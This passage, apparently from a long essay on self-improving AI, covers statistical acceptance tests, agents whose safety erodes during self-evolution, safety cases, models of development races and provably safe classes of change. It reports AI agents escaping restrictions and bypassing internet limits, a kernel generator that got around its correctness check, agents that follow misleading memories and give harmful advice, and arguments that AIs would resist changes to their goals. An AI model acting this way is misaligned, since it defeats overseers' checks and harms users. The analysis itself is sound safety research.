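The billionth test needs less than six times as much evidence as the first. But the test only compares average scores. Showing that a change is very unlikely to corrupt an AI's goals is harder and would take far more trials. Suppose a candidate solves one percent more tasks but deletes all of a user's files once in a million tasks. Its average score is higher, so the test correctly accepts it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not limit catastrophic losses of this kind.

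The guarantee also requires that the scoring rule stay the same throughout, that the tasks be a fair sample of those the designers care about, and that no candidate can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk the system has used. A change to any of these needs its own justification. The verifier is therefore as fixed as the unalterable proof checker that some designers would use to get around Löb's theorem.

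Whether the evidence is affordable depends mainly on the cost of each trial. In an experiment with an image classifier, Wu and colleagues ran 25,000 pairs in about half a minute. The system adopted a change that raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4 to 77.4 percent, then rejected a second change that had looked slightly better during development but showed no gain on a fresh sample. Coding agents are far more expensive to test. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $6 per attempt at a task, confirming even a ten-point gain with the same test would cost about $28,000, more than the entire 80-round run cost. A more efficient test would need fewer attempts.

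Strict tests also reject good changes. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with only 512 observations per test, a certain moderate improvement had a 29 percent chance of passing an ordinary test with a 5 percent error rate, but only a 5 percent chance of passing at the stricter level set for the tenth test. A developer who wants statistical confidence therefore loses time and good changes, much as one who wants proof does.

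The strict rule had mixed benefits in their simulations. In one, which simulated a program for calculating integrals, a rule that adopted any candidate with a better result on eight trial tasks made at least one harmful change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs, while the strict rule made none. But the strict rule needed about nine times as many trials and raised the final success rate only from 75.8 to 77.7 percent. An ordinary 5 percent test for each change did equally well and used slightly fewer trials. In another set of simulations, the strict rule made fewer errors than the ordinary test, but nearly all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect. It finished with lower performance because it missed more real improvements.

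Two later projects build on similar ideas. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) applies a fixed error budget to a coding agent whose underlying model stays frozen. The tests are "anytime-valid", meaning the system can check results as they arrive and stop once they are clear enough. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Luck may explain part of these small gains. Wu and colleagues note that Sengupta does not prove that the parts are safe in combination. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a validation rule under which a system can reliably adopt new harnesses. They also prove that the resources needed for verification and evaluation put an upper limit on the system's performance.

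If a bad change gets through, the developer can often restore the earlier version. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that this undoes only the effects that the recovery system covers. For example, restoring an agent's old code does not recall an email it has already sent. The paper therefore recommends limits on spending and physical actions.

### Safety that nobody was testing

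Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but their benchmarks measured only coding. They warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could make any resulting safety problems worse with each generation.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4 percent of the requests. With the strategies in its instructions, it refused 54.4 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The agent had been practising ordinary bug fixes. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the strategies would undo the damage.

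They also found that safety declined when training changed a model's weights. Several models that trained on tasks they had created themselves all scored worse on safety benchmarks afterwards. For some of them, the researchers measured safety every ten steps during 200 steps of training and saw a gradual fall. This differs from the argument about repeated risk, in which one bad change ruins the goals at once. Gradual damage is easier to notice, but a test that compares each version only with the previous one may still miss it. If the test allows the refusal rate to drop by half a percentage point with each change, a hundred accepted changes can lower it by 50 points. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this "bio-creep". Comparing every version with the original would catch the decline.

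Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models a memory of past cases in which some actions had earned good feedback. Top models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated those actions in more than 60 percent of tests, even though the actions now harmed the people the models were serving. For example, one medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote most of these memories by hand, so the figure measures how easily such memories mislead a model, not how often they would arise in practice.

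*SEABench* (2026) objects that these comparisons do not show that self-improvement caused the failures. For example, extra text in the instructions might weaken a model's refusals whatever its content. The paper presents a benchmark designed to trace each failure to a particular step of self-improvement. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the gradual decline during training, and other studies have found a similar pattern. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined over as many as 800 steps, even when the agents learned only from harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), models that initially followed their safety training gradually stopped doing so when breaking the rules repeatedly earned high rewards.

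The results support the concern behind the demand for proof, since a property that the acceptance rule does not measure can deteriorate within a few rounds. They do not show that proof is the only remedy, because the systems Shao and colleagues studied select for task performance, and a developer could add safety to the tests. *SafeEvolve* (2026) does this. It changes one part of the harness at a time to correct observed safety failures, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps a record so that people can reverse each change. It can correct only the failures its tests reveal. A proof would cover every input, but it would need a formal specification of a harmful request, which nobody has.

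### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often rely on safety cases, which fall between a test result and a proof. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A developer could require a safety case before every training run or round of self-improvement.

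Suppose a developer wants to run the Darwin Gödel Machine for another thousand rounds. The main claim might be that its agents will continue to refuse nearly all requests for malicious code. The developer could support it with three smaller claims:

- The agents cannot alter the safety test or its results. The evidence could be a formal proof about the software that confines them.
- The test covers the kinds of request that the agents will receive. The evidence could be a review by security experts who tried to find gaps.
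- Every agent in the archive refuses at least 99 percent of the requests in the test. The evidence would be results on fresh requests.

No program can check this argument the way a proof checker checks a proof, because somebody has to judge whether the experts looked hard enough and whether the three claims together are sufficient. A safety case can include claims like the second, which nobody knows how to formalise, but the doubts about each claim add up. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86 percent. New agents also need new test results, so the third claim brings back the repeated risk unless the tests become stricter, as they do in the scheme of Wu and colleagues.

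A reviewer's main job is to find the claim that lacks good evidence. For the experiment with the invented tool results, that was the claim that the agents would keep printing the markers, which was supported only by an instruction telling them to.

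## Whether the delay lets less careful developers win

MIRI concluded in 2013 that a Friendly AI project needs some advantage over less careful competitors, and that nobody should leave that advantage to chance. The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Demanding proof delays a careful project.
2. Its rivals do not bear the delay.
3. The first project whose AI passes some threshold of ability settles the outcome for everyone.
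4. An AI that wins without proof is likely to be harmful.

If all four premises are true, a careful project that starts level with its rivals will probably lose, and the world will get the harmful AI that the proofs were supposed to prevent. People have disputed each premise.

### Who bears the delay

People at the Singularity Institute told Sotala and his co-author that the first premise was wrong. They expected research on Friendliness to produce good decisions about the architecture of any general AI, while rivals with worse designs would have to wait until computers were fast enough for something close to brute force. Sotala and his co-author replied that the finished system would still need practical shortcuts, so a team free to use them from the start would finish first. Later events favour their reply, since today's leading systems are large neural networks whose developers did not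 wait for proofs.

A careful project could also share its results, so that its rivals benefit from the delay. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a reader suggested that if one group finishes a theory of Friendliness while another finishes a powerful AI, they might be able to combine the two. In 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that this would be easy. He said that adding Friendliness to an AI not designed for it would be like making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm.

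### Whether one project would win

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the third premise in a 2008 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company called UberTool whose tools all help improve one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

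The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Six years later, his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without taking over anything. Hanson thought this happened because good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

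Yudkowsky thought the difference was how directly a competitor's output improves the competitor. A better AI design produces a better designer, while a better computer mouse makes a programmer only slightly more productive. He also expected AI projects with different values, or those pursuing a single great prize, to share less than Engelbart shared with his fellow scientists. Hanson considered sharing very important because he believed that leaks of information had kept the first farmers and industrialists from getting much further ahead.

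In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong argued that a lead of a few months, which usually matters little, could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. If AI made technology advance by ten years every month, for example, a country three months behind would have weapons 30 years out of date. They also noted that the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet test came four years after the American one, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project.

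Hanson's objection is convincing for an AI whose progress depends on new chips, new data and other people's discoveries. It is weaker for one that can improve mostly by changing its own software. If he is right, a careful project that finishes second loses customers and influence but still affects what happens next.

### What an unsafe victory is worth

Goertzel rejected the fourth premise because he thought nobody could yet estimate how an AI without a proof would turn out. But the race gives some reason to expect a bad winner because, as Shulman and Armstrong observed, the developers most likely to lead are those who estimate the risk most optimistically or take it least seriously.

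Some developers justified skipping safety work altogether by arguing that if they delayed, people who cared nothing for Friendliness would beat them. Yudkowsky answered in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that winning with an unsafe system gains nothing, because a project can be better than all its competitors and still build an AI that kills everyone. He admitted that he used to make the developers' argument. He suspected that AI researchers could easily picture a rival's triumph in the newspapers, while the possibility of killing six billion people by their own mistake did not seem real to them.

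Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so he thought a project that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. He also thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

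That reply is a good argument against dropping safety altogether, but not against a compromise. In the invented example below, the careful project has one rival, whose AI has a 10 percent chance of turning out well.

| Careful project's policy | Chance that it wins | Chance that its AI turns out well | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every change | 20% | 90% | 26% |
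| Partial checks | 45% | 60% | 32.5% |
| No more care than the rival | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Matching the rival's carelessness is the worst choice, as Yudkowsky argued. But partial checks do better than full proof in this example, because they greatly improve the project's chance of winning. Full proof would be the better choice if the rival were slower or partial checks were less reliable. Yudkowsky would dispute the 60 percent, since he thought partial checks were almost certain to fail over a billion changes.

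### A model of the race

The table treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a rival may also adjust its safety precautions in response to competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out what happens when every team does this.

In one model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Differences in capability usually decide the race when μ is large, but a team can easily win by taking risks when μ is small.

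A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

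- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is es. The expected gain is ε × es/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less safe. The expected loss is ε/n.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, so the gain and the loss must be equal. This gives

s = μ/(en)

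or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both started at 0.8, each would gain 0.8ε from a small cut and lose only 0.5ε, so they would keep cutting until they reached 0.5.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The second team would have to lower its own safety level to just below s − Δ to win, and losing is worth s(1 − e) to it. It has no reason to compete if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, again up to 1.

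These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Greater enmity always increases the danger, and so does a smaller role for skill. Adding teams usually increases it too, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

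Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' progress, because no team can tell that it is behind or that a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and choosing research directions in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

The teams in this model choose at the same time, but the result changes if one of them can commit first. If one team publicly binds itself to s = 1 in the case in the first row with no information, a rival that chooses safety s wins with probability 1 − s²/2. The rival's expected payoff is then s(1 − s²/2), which is highest at s ≈ 0.82. The committed team wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 percent. The rival becomes more careful because it can now do so and still be likely to win.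 A developer who insists on proof might have a similar effect if its rivals believe it and use their lead to be more careful.

### What later models change

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even a very severe shared disaster would not deter developers from a race in which the winner takes everything. Suppose that whoever goes first has a probability p of causing a disaster that does harm D to everyone. Going first is worth the prize minus pD, and letting a rival go first is worth −pD, so going first is better by the value of the prize, however large D is. This assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless and is no more dangerous than the developer who is deciding.

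*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the first of these assumptions. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change their speed at any moment, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced AI is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

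For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and by 5 percent if they only keep pace with the safety threshold. If racing from the threshold brings a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year, both firms are better off if they both keep pace. Each may still be tempted to break away, so they can end up racing even when the risk makes racing worse for both.

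Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the 2013 model on the effect of knowing a rival's progress. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal systems can do until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take risks. When firms can make repeated choices, the same knowledge lets them respond if a rival starts to pull ahead. AI development seems closer to this second case because it goes on for years.

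High risk does not always encourage restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a danger that persists after firms stop, for instance because their existing systems remain dangerous. If this danger is severe but constant, it gives firms no reason to stop and even prolongs the race, since firms that expect disaster anyway have little future profit to protect. They stop only if each further step adds enough danger. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other pause when they are slightly above the safety threshold but race when they are far above it.

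*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the danger of racing with a numerical example in which three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on more capable AI. The dangerous period begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule on research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

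These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75 percent come from someone else's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The comparisons within the model are more useful. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. If a single lab slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would require a rule that binds every lab. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, since none could then get ahead.

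A developer slowed by proofs will often be behind, and people who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they trailed their opponent, and their choices also depended on the opponent's earlier behaviour. A careful developer could therefore start out requiring proof and stop requiring it as the gap widens. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that companies could keep cutting back on safety until even the winner barely benefits.

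A country's incentive to race depends largely on how bad it is to lose. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), if a race ends without a disaster, the losing country receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model. When W is small, a country gains little by racing and has a selfish reason to prefer a moratorium.

### Races between self-improving AIs

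These models are about companies and countries, but in CLR's post on self-improvement races, Caspar Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to AIs that compete by rewriting themselves. An AI can improve faster if it doesn't first prove that each change preserves its goals, so each competitor has a reason to risk altering its own goals. If they all do so, the winner may be an AI whose goals none of them wanted.

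Oesterheld thinks that AIs might race harder than people. Most people's values are fairly similar, so either side in a contest between two countries might prefer the other's victory to an AI that nobody controls. But if an AI with human values faces an AI with very strange ones, defeat could be about as bad for it as the corruption of its own goals, so it has less to lose by racing. In the 2013 model, this means an enmity (e) close to 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information, raising e from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chosen safety from 1 to 0.5.

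However, AIs may be better than people at communicating and finding compromises. Oesterheld concludes that it is important to find out whether AIs can cooperate to avoid such races. The problem also weakens one argument for building AI, namely that an AI with humane values could stop less compassionate ones from colonising space. The humane AI might lose those values in the struggle.

### How long to check each successor

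A small calculation shows how the threat of a rival changes the amount of checking that makes sense. All the numbers in this illustration are invented. An AI will hand over control to a better successor 100 times. If it spends v days checking a successor, the chance that it misses a fatal error is 0.05e^(−v), so it misses 5 percent of the time with no checking and about 1.8 percent after one day. During each day of checking, there is a chance h that a rival overtakes it and settles the outcome. The AI succeeds if it makes no fatal error and nobody overtakes it:

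chance of success = (1 − 0.05e^(−v))^100 × e^(−100hv)

The best v is reached when another day of checking would reduce the danger of an error by as much as it increases the danger of being overtaken, which gives v = ln(0.05(1 + h)/h).

| Daily chance that a rival overtakes | Best checking time per successor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6.2 days | 93% |
| 0.1% | 3.9 days | 61% |
| 1% | 1.6 days | 7% |
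| 5.3% or more | none | 0.6% |

An AI with no rivals could keep checking until the risk was negligible. When h is 1 percent, even the best policy usually fails. Under that policy, the AI is more likely than not to make a fatal error if no rival overtakes it first. An AI that ignored its rivals and spent 3.9 days on each successor would do worse, with a 2 percent chance of success.

Proof would help if it were fast enough. Suppose a proof removes all chance of error but takes d days per successor, so that the AI succeeds with probability e^(−100hd). Proof then beats the best amount of ordinary checking if it takes less than about 4.9 days when h is 0.1 percent, or less than about 2.6 days when h is 1 percent. A closer race leaves less time for proof, but removing the other competitors' lead would help far more than speeding up the proofs by a day or two.

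### Whether rivals' AIs would slow themselves down

A careless developer might face the delay anyway, if its AI refused to improve itself without a guarantee. Salib, whose paper appeared on the legal website Lawfare in 2024, thinks this is likely. He argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI.

His example is an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips and came to care about bending metal. It trains a successor with the same rewards. The successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it is a disaster by the first AI's standards and competes with the first AI for metal. Copying the reward rule did not help, because the first AI's actual goal is spread across billions of weights that it cannot interpret. In a comment on the Alignment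 Forum, petersalib added that an AI that modifies itself takes the same risk as one that builds a separate successor.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities. He expects them to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn how to align a successor. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, but few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs follow the same order, they will want to stop at about human level until they have solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it first. Salib also thinks AIs could avoid racing each other, since they might be able to inspect each other's code and there would be only a few of them at first.

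MIRI's 2013 point about genetic algorithms is that an intelligence explosion might start with systems too crude to take their successors' goals into account. Salib answers that improvement by chance is less reliable than deliberate research. But he excludes from his argument AI tools that people use to improve AI and that do not understand their own goals, and he calls such tools a serious danger. He also accepts that people might push AI past human level themselves.

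Those exceptions cover most of what developers do today. Researchers started the Darwin Gödel Machine, chose its benchmark and decided when to stop, and its agents rewrote their code because the procedure required it. The agents did not need to want better successors. An AI that hesitated would also protect only the goals it already has, which might be harmful, and an AI in one of Oesterheld's races might gamble even if it understood the danger. Salib's argument is a reason to expect some capable AIs to resist changes to their goals, but it gives a careful developer little reason to expect rivals to slow down.

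### What developers did in 2026

Developers have begun to discuss the race openly. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the AI company Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy reflects the race argument that a pause makes sense only for a developer far enough ahead to avoid being overtaken.

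Competition does not prevent every delay, at least when the danger has already appeared in a developer's own systems. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke out of their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

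The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back joint work between countries on tools for pacing AI. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

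Six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. A binding limit would be hard to enforce. Shulman and Armstrong noted in 2011 that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so checking compliance would require very intrusive monitoring. A country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might also become too powerful to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help with enforcement, if those systems had not already caused a catastrophe.

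These pauses and proposals concern testing, security and outside evaluation. None of them requires a developer to prove that a change to an AI preserves the AI's goals before making the change. A developer willing to pause for two weeks to repair its security might not be willing to pause for the years that such proofs could take.

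## Which kinds of self-improvement can be shown safe in advance

A developer could avoid most of the delay by proving one theorem and applying it to thousands of changes, much as the proof about insertion sort applies to every list. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) describes the alternative, in which developers need a new, extremely arduous safety proof by hand for every revision of an agent's software.

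### What makes a class of changes safe

A safe class for a property I is a set C of changes that meets three conditions:

1. A quick test recognises members of C. It may overlook some members, but it never admits a change from outside C.
2. One theorem, which the developer proves beforehand, covers every member. For every system p that has I and every change c in C, the successor c(p) also has I.
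3. The test and the theorem apply to the successor just as they did to p, so the system can keep making changes from C without a new proof.

If the original system has I, then by induction so does its successor after any number of these changes. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the test only has to recognise members of C, not evaluate arbitrary programs. Moser and colleagues mention "update languages whose effect on the score is decidable" as one restriction that might restore guarantees, but they leave open which restriction restores which guarantee. An empty class meets all three conditions, so the difficulty is finding classes with useful members.

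Closure under repetition is easy to lose. Imagine a version of the customer program that inserts each new name at its proper place in the alphabetical list and searches from the top. Its engineers consider two changes:

- Change A installs binary search, which is much faster.
- Change B puts new names at the bottom of the list, which saves moving up to a million entries to make room.

Switching to binary search is harmless if the list stays in order, and adding new names at the bottom is harmless if the program still searches from the top. With both changes, the program misses some new names, as the original customer program did after its rewrite. A checker that only tests whether each change would harm the unmodified program approves them both.

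The engineers can fix this by choosing a stronger property, such as "the list is in order, and the search finds every name on an ordered list". Change A preserves this property but change B does not, so the class no longer includes B. The engineers could instead require the search to read every entry, which would allow B and rule out A. Either choice gives a class that is closed under repetition but excludes one useful improvement.

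### Keeping every change small

Small changes are an obvious candidate for self-improvement that can be shown safe in advance. In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when changes are gradual. A system could run a new part slowly and speed it up as confidence in it grows, or install it in only a few copies of itself at first. These precautions are sensible, but showing in advance that such changes are safe also requires a proof.

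*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives a test for robot controllers. Engineers verify one controller, with parameters θ₀, on a fixed list of scenarios and record the margin m, the closest the robot's path comes to an obstacle. They also need a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance x moves the path by at most Lx. The test accepts any controller whose parameters lie within r = m/L of θ₀.

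Suppose the original path clears every obstacle by a margin m of 1 metre, and L is 0.5, so the radius r is 2. A controller at distance 1.5 strays at most 0.75 metres from that path and still clears every obstacle by at least 25 centimetres. But if the system then treats this controller as the new centre and moves another 1.5 in the same direction, its path may shift by a total of 1.5 metres and hit an obstacle. The class is closed only if the system always measures from θ₀, which means it can never move further than r from θ₀. Scrivens's estimates for four language-model designs suggest that the ball has room for only about 2 to 12 steps, after which the system must verify a new centre to go further.

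Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted a change as safe if the model's error in predicting text stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball passed, but so did 92 of 100 outside it, so the experiment was a weak test of the boundary. Scrivens estimated L from random samples, with a safety factor of five, so the guarantee depends on that estimate.

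The paper contrasts the ball with a gate that classifies each change as safe or unsafe by its features. When the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, the gate can accept fewer unsafe changes only by rejecting more safe ones. In one calculation, a classifier that accepts one unsafe change on average can accept at most about 87 of a million safe changes, while a ball test accepts about 500,000. This comparison overstates the ball's advantage, because the changes it accepts are all small changes around one centre and do not build on one another. The classifier also has to decide every case on evidence of the same quality, whereas the statistical tests of Wu and colleagues collect more evidence as they go.

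A proof that a self-modifying AI will keep safe goals lacks a measure of how far the network's weights are from harmful ones. An engineer can measure a robot's distance from a wall, but nobody knows how to make the equivalent measurement for an AI's goals.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A change that leaves every output the same cannot damage a property that depends only on outputs. Compilers make such changes when they translate a program into machine code and rearrange it to run faster. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. To check that a change is covered by the proof, a developer checks that it came from that compiler. The guarantee also holds over repeated changes, because if the second version behaves like the first and the third behaves like the second, the third also behaves like the first. CompCert is the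 best existing example, though its long development shows how much work one general theorem can take.

Translation validation covers the same class with less work. The developers prove that a checker is sound instead of proving the compiler correct. On each run, the checker compares the program before and after translation and accepts the result only if it can establish that they are equivalent. The compiler can then be any program, including one that an AI rewrites every day. The checker will sometimes reject a correct translation, and the system then keeps the old version.

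These rewrites can damage properties that the theorem leaves out. For example, a login program might check a password letter by letter, always reading to the end. An optimised version that stops at the first wrong letter gives the same answers, but an attacker who measures how long each check takes can find the letters one at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion.

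Rounding causes a different problem. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the first sum is rounded back to 100 million. Subtracting first gives 1. A compiler that reorders a sum may therefore change the answer, and much of the work of speeding up neural networks involves reordering sums.

### Kernels and algorithms designed by AI

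AI systems have begun to improve the software that trains AI in this way. The basic unit of that software is the kernel, which here means a small program that does a network's heavy arithmetic on a chip. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini language models propose changes to code and an automatic evaluator scores them. Its results were checked in different ways.

| AlphaEvolve's result | How people or programs can check it | Improvement |
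|---|---|---|
| A method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | Exact algebra | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| A rule for cutting large matrices into blocks | General theorem about blocks, plus timing | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training 1% shorter |
| A faster attention kernel | Random inputs, then human experts | About 32% faster |

A program can prove the matrix multiplication method correct for every pair of matrices by expanding the formulas and checking that all 4,096 coefficients agree. The proof covers only that algorithm, so each new one needs its own check.

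The blocking rule comes closer to belonging to a safe class. A kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. Every permitted way of cutting them gives the same product, apart from rounding, so one theorem covers every rule the AI could propose. Gemini models found the rule, and it speeds up Gemini's training, so this is a small case of self-improvement within a class that can almost be shown safe in advance.

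The gain is small because, as with many speed-ups, the part that got faster takes up little of the total time. Making the kernel 23 percent faster shortened training by only 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version could not save more than about 5 percent.

Tests alone have worked less well. In February 2025, Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the usual ones. Users soon found that some were not that fast, and Sakana admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check. The coding agents that searched in 2026 for a faster program together with a proof of equivalence would have had to prove each kernel equivalent, which is impossible for an incorrect kernel if the specification and axioms are right.

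### Whether pure speed-ups are safe

Running a program faster does not change its answer if the program runs to the end before answering. A sorting routine, for example, returns the same list on any correct processor, so it is safe to move such a program to a faster processor that carries out the same instructions. Manufacturers rely on this when they sell new processors that run decades-old software. Someone still has to check that the new processor is correct, because some chips, such as the 1994 Pentium, are faulty.

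The theorem fails for a program that searches until its time runs out. An AI that manages customer service overnight might examine as many plans as it can and carry out the one it expects to leave the fewest open complaints in the morning. On its old computer it examines a million plans, and the best is to refund some customers and repair a broken web page. On a computer a thousand times faster, it also finds a plan to delete the complaint form and close every open case, and it carries out that plan because it leaves no open complaints.

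Not one line of the program has changed. The AI still picks the plan that scores best among those it has examined, so it has kept its criterion exactly. What it has lost is the property its owners cared about, which held only because the search was too weak to reach the gap in the goal's wording. If a share q of all plans exploits that gap, and the AI examines N plans at random, its chance of finding at least one is

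1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a billion, the chance of finding at least one such plan is about 0.1 percent among a million plans and 63 percent among a billion. An AI that searches intelligently may find one much sooner.

Extra speed can also break a property that depends on people. If reviewers can read 100 actions a day, they can read everything done by an AI that takes 100 actions a day, but only 1 percent of what it does once it runs a hundred times faster. For a searching AI, extra speed can therefore be classed as safe only for properties that don't depend on how well the goal is worded or how fast anyone else can react.

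### Better search behind an unchanged checker

An AI can make its search much stronger without this danger if a reliable checker stands between the search and the world. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The agent also has a fallback policy f, which gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. Each decision then has three steps:

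1. The agent makes an observation o.
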